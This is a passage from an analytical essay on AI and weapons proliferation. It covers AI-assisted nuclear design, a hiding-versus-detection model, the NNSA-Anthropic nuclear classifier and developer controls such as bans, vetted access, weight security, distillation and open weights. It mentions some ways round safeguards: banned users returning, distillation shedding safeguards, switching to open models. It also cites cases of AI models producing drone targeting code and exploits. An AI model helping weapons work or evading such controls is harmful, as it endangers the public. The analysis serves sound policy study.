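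His main evidence is Aires Tide, an 11-foot test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a warhead would meet on the way to its target. The laboratories designed it with a commercial AI model and two supercomputers, then 3D-printed it. NNSA (2026) says this was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. 3Dnatives (2026) reports that the work took five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. None of these figures separates the AI's contribution from that of the printer or the supercomputers.

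The two flight tests in May 2026 were also fairly undemanding. The laboratories dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet, whereas a warhead on a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere from space at many times the speed of sound. Aires Tide also carries no nuclear material, so the project avoided the slowest and most expensive parts of warhead production.

Outsiders can't get the same help from a commercial model. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that commercial models "often fall short" on the agency's questions because the specialised data they would need is available only inside the laboratories. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore have therefore built their own prototype. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own records and shares only the resulting weights. Software averages the three sets of weights and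 sends the result back for another round of training.

The United States has records from more than a thousand nuclear tests. A better general-purpose model may help a newcomer with textbook physics, but it can't reconstruct measurements that nobody published. On this evidence, AI currently does more for established nuclear powers than for anyone trying to join them.

### Hiding a programme and finding one

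A state that wants to build nuclear weapons in secret has to avoid detection while it makes the fissile material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and governments gather intelligence from satellites and intercepted messages. Both efforts concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing because these need large buildings or give off detectable traces. Assembling the weapon can take place in a small laboratory and is much harder to spot.

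Allison and Herzog argue that AI helps both states that hide nuclear weapons work and the inspectors who look for it. AI may replace some of the specialists a state would otherwise have to recruit, and simulations may replace some tests that outsiders would notice. If 3D printing also reduces the need for foreign parts, fewer suppliers will be able to report suspicious orders. Inspectors can use AI to search satellite pictures for new construction and shipping records for suspicious purchases. The body that monitors the nuclear test ban already uses machine learning to help tell explosions from earthquakes. Detecting a hidden plant automatically is harder because its owners try to disguise it.

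General AI models and inspection may not improve at the same speed. Companies improve their models continuously because customers pay for them, while inspection tends to improve after a scandal. The IAEA, for instance, gained wider powers only after inspectors discovered in 1991 how much of Iraq's programme they had missed.

Allison and Herzog turn this argument into a model. *P* measures a state's ability to hide a programme and starts at 20. *D* measures everyone else's ability to detect it and starts at 50. The gap, *A* = *P* − *D*, determines the chance of detection:

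chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + exp(0.4*A*)).

The chance of detecting an attempt falls from 98% when detection is ten points ahead to 12% when hiding is ten points ahead, so the result depends almost entirely on when hiding overtakes detection. The model uses an average of one secret attempt every 20 years, and about nine in ten attempts go unnoticed after the crossover. If hiding technology doubles every three years at first, it overtakes detection after 6.3 years. That leaves 3.7 years of the decade, with about 0.17 undetected attempts expected (3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9) and a 16% chance of at least one. If it doubles every seven months at first, the crossover comes after about 13 months and the chance is 33%.

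The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years. In the last two columns, more states try once hiding is far ahead of detection.

| Initial doubling time of hiding technology | Modest detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Modest upgrades, more states try | Large upgrades, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
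| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well unless AI advances extremely fast, in which case governments would have to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The second half of that conclusion is less convincing than the first because it depends on the numbers they chose. In the fastest case, *P* climbs towards a ceiling of 120, while *D* reaches only 82 even with the large upgrades. A higher limit on *D* could reverse the result.

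The seven-month doubling time is also doubtful for this purpose. It comes from the growth of some AI capabilities, and an AI system that writes better code doesn't make an enrichment plant smaller or reduce its electricity use. Allison and Herzog accept that materials and physics set limits, and they describe their model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. An attempt that goes undetected in their model also may not produce a bomb. A state could hide its programme for ten years and still fail, just as badly run programmes have failed in the open.

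The scholar Montgomery takes a more optimistic view, expecting states to struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as many did with older ones. Others reply that commercial AI is already so widespread that most states have people who know how to use it. Most states do have people who can use chatbots, but a nuclear programme also needs people who can run a centrifuge hall. The historical record favours Montgomery so far, although nearly all of it predates useful AI models.

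### The nuclear classifier

NNSA has also worked to keep AI models from helping others build nuclear weapons. In April 2024, its experts began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for telling weapons work apart from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations.

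NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

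Those three figures are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. With so few, a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations could still have flagged none of them.

Real users rarely ask how to build a bomb, so even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, the classifier would catch 948 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others. More than nine in ten flags would be mistakes, and a person or another system would have to separate them from the correct ones.

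The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that only discussed events. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was switched on. Anthropic says the classifier performed well, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for real conversations.

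It is also unclear how long the partnership will last. After Trump's order in February 2026, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*. Anthropic had planned to share its approach with other AI companies, but they would still need NNSA's help to build their own versions, because only the government's weapons experts can check whether the list of warning signs is right.

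## The argument that AI speeds up weapons as well as medicine

Some of the companies whose models the US weapons laboratories have used also promise that AI will cure diseases. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If AI can do that for medicine, it might do something similar for weapons. The argument that it will has four premises:

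1. AI speeds up research in general.
2. Nobody can keep that gain to beneficial fields.
3. Weapons face bottlenecks no tighter than those in medicine.
4. Harm can arrive before the defences against it.

People draw three conclusions from these premises, often without separating them: states will get better arsenals, more actors will get weapons that already exist, and someone will invent new kinds of weapon. Each conclusion needs different evidence. For example, German chemists first made sarin in 1938, so an armed group that wants it today needs old knowledge, some skill and the materials rather than faster science.

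### A century of research in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues in detail that research will speed up across many fields. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that the number of AI copies companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times more efficient to run and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much of the world's research thinking as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to AI's rate.

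Technology advances more slowly than research effort grows, because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel hinder one another. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, which means nearly doubling it every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, once AI's research effort matches people's, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

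That leaves a thousandfold margin in thinking, but a thousand designers waiting for the same test result won't get it sooner than one would. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so the world could still make a century of progress in a decade even if medicine didn't advance, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced fast enough.

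This reply weakens the comparison between medicine and weapons. The two authors say drug development would speed up less than other fields because its experiments are slow. A forecast of average progress is therefore weak evidence about cancer drugs or any particular weapon. The dangers they describe also depend on different kinds of progress. Cheaper engineering of pathogens would come from better biology, and swarms of insect-sized drones from better robotics. The much larger nuclear arsenals they fear would come from automated factories building more of a weapon that states already know how to make.

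### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a bomb that needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could have begged other physicists to keep quiet, but he could have persuaded them only by explaining why. A government could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but neither measure would have worked for long. Sooner or later, people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened.

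Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wanting to cause destruction. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

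Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objected that the urn makes disaster sound inevitable, since anyone who keeps drawing will eventually draw everything in it. The thought experiment establishes the more modest point that the world was lucky bombs were hard to make, because nobody in 1933 knew they would be. But if physics allows no easy route to a nuclear bomb, faster research won't create one.

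The danger depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could release a sufficiently deadly disease, one success would kill billions. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be over 8,000 people today.

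Reducing the number of willing attackers would help less than it seems. The number needed for devastation might be one or many thousands, depending on the weapon. Suppose it is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to 10,000. Halving the number of willing attackers would then prevent devastation in only about 7.5% of cases. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by 5 to 10%.

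He also describes a danger that could come from existing nuclear powers with ordinary motives. If a technology made it easy to find missile submarines, each power might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first.

Felix Choussat makes a more direct case that AI will spread weapons. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, he separates weapons whose cost is mostly expertise from those whose cost is mostly materials. In effect, he is asking how large *s* is in the earlier cost formula. He expects AI to help most with biological, chemical and cyber weapons and much less with nuclear ones. The distinction is sensible, but his main historical example is weaker than he thinks. He writes that technical help would have made Aum Shinrikyo's weapons many orders of magnitude more lethal, yet the members working on its anthrax already knew that their strain was harmless. Choussat also expects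 AI to help design new superweapons, which he acknowledges are speculative.

Amodei raises the same fear in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). People with the training to cause mass death have usually had careers and a good deal to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers have lacked that training. He worries that AI will give these would-be killers the abilities of trained experts. This could happen even if AI never made a scientific discovery, because the worry is about existing knowledge reaching more people.

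### What AI has done for medicine so far

Evidence that AI speeds up research is strongest for narrow tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this would in some ways have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. Knowing a protein's structure helps chemists look for a drug, but they still have to find one that works in people.

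Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further in testing than most AI-designed drugs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to block and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, those on one of the doses gained an average of about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

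*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. Ten had completed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, and four of them had passed, which is about normal. With only ten drugs, a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74% would fit the result.

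The US regulator approved 48 new drugs in 2019 and 50 in 2024, so AI had not visibly increased the total by then. But a drug whose development began with AlphaFold's help in 2021 would normally still have been in trials. If AI has already made medical research twice as fast, the effect may not appear in approvals until the 2030s.

Claims about general-purpose models are harder to assess. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times. Both accounts could be true, because Claude could have helped even if others did most of the work. Nobody has measured how much longer the Copenhagen group would have needed without the model, so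 we don't know how much it sped up the research.

In February 2026 Pruet and colleagues wrote that there were very few measurements of AI's impact on science and no sound way to project it. They contrasted two views that national leaders hear. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science if good predictions from a wrong theory keep researchers from looking for a better one. Astronomers, for instance, predicted the planets' positions fairly well for centuries while believing the planets went round the Earth.

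On this evidence, AI greatly speeds up parts of research, but it is unclear whether it speeds up research as a whole. If it does, states should gain the most in weapons, because they have the scientists, secret data and test ranges to turn new results into arms. New kinds of weapon would also become more likely. But faster research is little reason to think that existing weapons will reach more actors, which depends on whether AI can teach existing skills to people who lack them.

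### Keeping the gain to good uses

Research on superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, shows why progress is hard to confine to one field. Known superconductors need extreme cold. AI is starting to look useful in the search for ones that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such a material would help power grids and medical scanners, but it could also make it practical to deploy sensors that detect submarines by the faint magnetic disturbance of their hulls. The chemists who found it might never have thought about submarines, and a government couldn't give it to hospitals while keeping it from navies.

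The same holds for general skills, such as the toxicity prediction that Urbina's team used to design poisons or the ability to correct a drone's flight code. A developer who removed these skills would also remove much of what customers pay for.

Keeping a model closed may only delay the spread of weapons capability. In a comment beneath *AI and Cheap Weapons*, someone who appears to be Choussat argues that the main danger is the falling cost of training a capable model, rather than companies publishing one. The commenter compares this with cryptography, which governments once controlled for strategic reasons and which spread when computing became cheap. The comparison suits software better than weapons, because anyone with a computer can encrypt a message, while someone with a capable model still has to find a laboratory or a rocket motor.

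The claim that nobody can keep the gain to beneficial fields is too strong, because some knowledge is narrow enough to withhold. The three US weapons laboratories built their own model partly because commercial ones lack their secret data. Having access to a technology also isn't the same as being able to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who co-wrote the study of Aum Shinrikyo, told Pruet and colleagues that an armed force unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

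*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence institute RUSI, calls the proliferation of lethal autonomous weapons inevitable but divides them into three levels, from simplest to most advanced: a "minimum viable product" that just about works, systems that a military can buy ready-made, and "boutique" systems. The levels differ greatly in sophistication and in what they require of the user. The difficulty of confining AI's benefits is a reason to expect more actors to get simple versions of existing weapons, but a much weaker reason to expect a militia to get a boutique system.

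### Design time and testing time

AI is likely to shorten design more than testing, so projects that spend most of their time on design will gain the most. Suppose AI makes design five times faster and changes nothing else. A project with *D* years of design and *R* years of other work then takes *D*/5 + *R* years. The figures below are invented, and each project takes ten years without AI.

| Project | Design | Testing and production | Total with AI | Time saved |
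|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with long trials | 2 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 16% |
| Weapon that is hard to design | 5 years | 5 years | 6 years | 40% |
| Antibiotic with short trials | 6 years | 4 years | 5.2 years | 48% |
| Missile with many flight tests | 2 years | 8 years | 8.4 years | 16% |

In the first two rows the weapon gains much more than the medicine, and in the last two the medicine gains more. A project's purpose doesn't affect the calculation. An antibiotic can have short trials because patients recover or get worse within days. A long-range missile may need years of flight tests because each launch is expensive and a failure can set the programme back by months.

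Design can be a small part of the time it takes to develop a vaccine. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The US regulator authorised it in December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days of those eleven months, unless it also sped up trials or manufacturing.

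Amodei expects AI to shorten clinical trials by producing more effective drugs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he argues that many trials take so long because the drugs barely work, which makes their effects hard to detect. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. The company could then recruit 300 people instead of 1,200, which takes less time. This doesn't help much when the disease develops slowly. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia has to wait for some of the participants to develop dementia, however good the drug is.

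Better drug candidates could help medicine more than faster design. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a company would need to test five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. That would help far more than saving 1.6 years on one of them. The table doesn't include this gain, so it probably understates how much AI could help medicine.

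Weapon makers can skip steps that drug companies can't, such as proving that a product is safe for the people it is used on. A regulator won't approve a heart drug that fails dangerously in one patient in five, but an armed group may accept a drone that hits its target one time in five, as Opus 5's code did in simulation. Large militaries are stricter because they need weapons that survive years in storage and don't explode near their own troops.

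Whether weapons face tighter bottlenecks than medicine thus depends on the weapon. Small drones face looser ones because their builders can test a new program the same afternoon, and malicious software faces even looser ones. A state without enriched uranium faces a much tighter bottleneck than any drug company. Biological weapons are harder to compare with medicine, because Hong's trial with novices did not test whether they could get dangerous materials. The premise that weapons face no tighter bottlenecks than medicine is false for states seeking their first nuclear weapon, but it can support the conclusion that AI will help states improve their arsenals in fields where design takes most of the time.

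### Vaccines against bioweapons

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attack easier relative to defence, or the reverse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) introduces it with a common online argument in which one person warns that AI will help anyone make a bioweapon and another replies that he'll ask his own AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok argues that the balance is stable, based partly on a long-run graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend despite centuries of new weapons.

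O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, accepts that the lack of a trend in deaths suggests some interesting kind of stability, but denies that deaths measure the offense-defense balance. He is right, because nuclear weapons gave attackers a huge advantage over anyone defending a city, yet have killed nobody in war since 1945, largely because governments fear retaliation. The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes a tenfold rise in deaths look small.

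Economic incentives are another reason for calm. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* compares fears of a badly upset balance with predictions in the early 2000s that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. Higher oil prices instead gave companies a reason to drill elsewhere and find substitutes. By analogy, people who face more attacks will pay for more protection. This response works well against fraud or burglary, where many small losses come before any large one, but it would work badly against an engineered pandemic if the first attack were also the worst.

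The balance between attack and defence might depend on how much attackers and defenders invest, a possibility that neither side of the debate considers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks as both attacker and defender increased their investment. In both models, extra investment favours the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. In the invasion model, a defender with few soldiers leaves gaps in the border that an invader with a few more can pass through, but these gaps close once the defender has enough soldiers.

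Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender have the same chance of finding each one. The attacker gets in by finding at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws on average, the attacker succeeds 61% of the time. At 50% each, this rises to 94%, but at 99% each, it falls to 9%, because the defender has found nearly all of them too. An AI model that helps both sides equally could therefore make the internet more dangerous for some years and safer after that.

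The calculation assumes that the defender's fix reaches every computer at once, but users install updates late, and GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into attacks during that delay. Physical defences take much longer to reach everyone. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations.

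If each infected person would infect three others, an epidemic keeps growing until two-thirds of people are immune. With a vaccine that protects 90% of those who take it, about 74% of the population would have to take it. AI might design the vaccine overnight, but factories would still have to make the doses, nurses would have to give them, and most people would have to agree to be vaccinated, while an attacker could spread the disease without anyone's agreement.

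The chance that at least one attack gets through depends heavily on how many people try. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 63% chance of letting through at least one of a hundred, but only a 10% chance of letting through at least one of ten. The common saying that attackers need only one success is misleading because it leaves out the number of attempts.

Defences can also be set up before an attack, and they can help even if they are imperfect. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light meant to kill germs in occupied rooms. If lamps halved the spread of the disease in the last example and masks cut the remaining spread by 40%, each infected person would infect 0.9 others on average (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak would shrink without a vaccine. These measures would also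 work against flu, so a government could justify some of the cost even if no attack came.

The balance between states raises a different problem, because one state's defence can threaten another. A country with effective missile defences could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the defences were ready. A shift towards attack can also leave states better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to fight. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they pay for big arsenals and still fight big wars. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and smaller. The model includes only two states, so it can't be applied to terrorists.

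The worry that harm will arrive before defences is most convincing for new kinds of weapon, because defenders can't stockpile treatments for threats they haven't foreseen. It is also serious for known diseases that spread from person to person. It is less convincing for existing conventional weapons spreading to more people. Armies already have jammers, guns and nets to stop small drones, for example, though a town far from any army may have none.

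### Developing protection first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed a response he calls differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, the order can still matter, because a vaccine that comes before the disease saves more people than one that comes after it.

Faster research makes the order in which weapons and defences arrive more important. Suppose a new weapon would become possible in year 5, and scientists would invent the defence in year 4. If governments needed two years to deploy the defence, people would be exposed for one year. If research were ten times faster, the defence would be invented after 0.4 years and the weapon would become possible after 0.5. The exposure would shrink to about five weeks if deployment also became ten times faster, but it would grow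 to 1.9 years if deployment still took two years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this mismatch by imagining the last century's inventions arriving at their normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Factories, parliaments and vaccination campaigns would fall behind the science.

In the example, a government that already had the defence and started deploying it today would finish in year 2, a year and a half after the weapon became possible. Delaying the weapon by that long would close the gap. Both halves of Bostrom's principle are useful, and a policy that only funded defences would leave people exposed.

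Choosing what to slow down is the hard part, though Bostrom gives some clear cases. He would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could enrich uranium in smaller plants with less energy, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to make. He would encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. He advises caution about DNA synthesis machines, which many honest laboratories want. General-purpose AI does not belong with either the technologies to discourage or those to encourage, since the same model might help design the lamp, the vaccine and the virus.

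Researchers can sometimes apply the principle to uses instead of whole technologies. For instance, they can give a vaccine team early access to a model's strongest biological abilities, or use the model to find flaws in a country's old software before attackers get a similar one. The head start lasts only the few months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. That may be enough time to fix a lot of software, but not to fit new ventilation in every school.

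Differential development also can't help if attackers keep their advantage over defenders however advanced technology becomes. Bostrom considers far more drastic measures for that case, including stronger global governance and a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack. He estimates that the monitoring system would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, but a government could use such a system against its opponents as easily as against terrorists.

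## Controls applied by AI developers

Governments may need years to deploy the protective measures that Bostrom recommends, but an AI company can change who uses its model in an afternoon. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can set rules for customers, screen their requests, close accounts, block access from certain countries, and limit some capabilities to users it has vetted. Each control stops a different group of people, and together they also place some burden on honest users.

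### Rules, regions and bans

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits designing and developing weapons. Such a rule deters customers with something to lose, such as a university or an engineering firm with a legal department, but an armed group can ignore it. Most honest users never notice the policy, though a lawful arms maker may have to buy from another developer.

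Regional limits are a cruder control. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, and it can enforce that rule by showing where a user is, without having to show what the user intends. It banned the researchers in its venom and toxin cases because of their location. The rule also excludes everyone else in those countries, including doctors and schoolteachers.

AI developers ban accounts after they have been misused. Investigators follow up a warning sign, look for other accounts that belong to the same people and close them all. They can catch projects whose individual requests look innocent. For example, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to draft tenders and request prices from suppliers, including prices for German-made magnetometers that were supposedly for biomedical work. Such requests are routine in business, but the manager also had Claude write briefings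 that described the purchases as a way round European trade controls, and Anthropic banned the account.

A company has to keep those conversations to connect them. Anthropic thinks that offering advanced biological abilities safely requires keeping at least some data. This is a drawback for a hospital with patient records or a drug company with an unpublished molecule, so some AI services promise to store nothing.

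A ban only blocks access to one company's models, so Anthropic also shares some of its findings with other developers and governments, and publishes some of them. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. Governments and rival companies can learn from such reports, but the reports may also draw a foreign government's attention to a scientist who has done nothing wrong and who may never learn the reason for it.

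Determined users got round some of these controls, and some came back after a ban.

### What the influenza and toxin cases show about classifiers

A developer chooses how cautious to make a classifier. A stricter setting stops more misuse but also more honest work.

Specialists doing legitimate work are more likely to be wrongly blocked at least once than a classifier's error rate suggests, because they send many requests. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless biology requests and its errors are independent, a student who asks one question has a 1% chance of being blocked, while a virologist who sends 200 requests during a project has an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

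Anthropic adjusts the strictness of its safeguards for each model. Its tests showed that 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so their safeguards mainly stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its newest models, so it launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology.

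The bird flu case tested the stricter safeguards. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. The research continued, but with less capable help. How much the classifiers achieved depends on how much weaker those models are than the best ones the researcher could otherwise have used. The classifiers will achieve less if Anthropic improves its cheap models without tightening their safeguards, or if the researcher switches to a better open-weight model.

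In the toxin cases, the classifiers were designed to allow the work, and widening them would not have solved the problem. If a poisoner and a chemist looking for a painkiller send the same requests, a classifier that blocks 90% of the poisoner's requests also blocks 90% of the chemist's. The nuclear classifier's task was easier because questions about building a bomb usually differ from questions about reactors or medicine.

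This is why Anthropic wants to offer frontier biological abilities only to vetted users. The argument is sound for this kind of research, but classifiers still stop a novice whose request is plainly about a known pathogen, and they make an expert work with a weaker model.

Guidance software poses the same problem for many more people, because drone hobbyists and robotics students who write flight code far outnumber scientists who redesign toxins. After finding the Yemen cell and other weapons projects, Anthropic introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It expects them to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, but argues that it is better to start with something and improve it. Whether the new classifiers are worth the disruption depends on how often they block hobbyists and students and how often they stop a weapons project, and outsiders cannot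 check either rate.

### Vetted access and the security of the weights

Under vetted access, the developer checks who a user is, where they work and why they need a capability, then lifts some of the blocks for that user. The checks give the developer information that the request alone doesn't contain.

Vetting people who apply to use a model's strongest biological abilities can exclude many honest applicants for each harmful one it stops. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 people apply and 20 of them mean harm. If vetting turns away 90% of the harmful applicants and 10% of the honest ones, two harmful people get in and 998 honest ones don't. That is about 55 honest applicants refused for each harmful one stopped. This may be justified if one success could start an epidemic, but may not be if the worst outcome is a single poisoning. Students, independent researchers and staff of small laboratories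 in poor countries would be refused more often than other honest applicants, because many of them can't easily show that a recognised institution supports them.

All these controls depend on the model's weights staying on the company's servers. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without a classifier or an account. Developers therefore watch for unusual transfers and limit which employees can access the weights. They can also limit how fast data leaves the servers. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief copying them at 10 megabytes a second needs about 28 hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft takes almost four months, which gives security staff much more time to notice. The limit mostly inconveniences the company's own researchers, since the answers sent to customers are short pieces of text.

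A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without access to its weights, by training another model on the first model's answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to unauthorised distillation by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way.

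Restricting access to a model seems to help protect it from distillation. Since February, Anthropic has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven laboratories in China, all aimed at models it sells to the public. It has seen none against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. However, the laboratories may have started with easier targets, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects.

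### Open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these controls. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, the company can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, whereas it could restrict a closed model the same day.

There are good reasons to release models openly despite the risks. Without open models, a few firms would decide which research gets help from AI. Independent researchers can examine how an open model works, test its safeguards and repeat one another's experiments on an unchanged copy, whereas a company can change or withdraw a closed model whenever it chooses. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Scientists in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can also use it, and no company can cut them off later.

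The main argument for holding a model back is that publication is irreversible. Suppose publishing brings benefits worth *b* a month, and the company is considering *t* months of further testing first. There is a chance *q* that the model has an undiscovered ability that would cause harm *H*, and a chance *d* that testing would reveal it in time for the company to cancel the release. Waiting is worthwhile if

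*qdH* > *bt*.

If *q* is 2%, *d* is 50% and the tests take three months, *H* has to exceed 25 years' worth of benefits. Most kinds of misuse would fall well short of that, though a pandemic might not.

*H* includes only the harm that this release adds. If people can already download Kimi K3, withholding another model of about the same ability prevents very little harm. Caution therefore matters most for the first open model to reach a dangerous level. One company's restraint may also delay such a model by only a few months, because open models have not been far behind closed ones.

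Boulanin and colleagues are also concerned that open release of highly capable models could affect how countries compete in military AI. An army that can download a strong model doesn't have to depend on a foreign supplier, and this independence attracts defence ministries as well as hospitals.

Anthropic acknowledges that open weights have many benefits and calls for urgent research into making them safer. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains from caution about open ones, which is a reason to want evidence from other sources as well.

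### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can make an open model safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Evo 2's developers tried this with human viruses, but further training partly undid the effect.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to train the models on it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. Filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

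Filtering therefore makes an open model less useful to someone who lacks the information, but it is much less effective against someone who already has the documents and wants help applying them. The models in the experiment were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remains in the training data.

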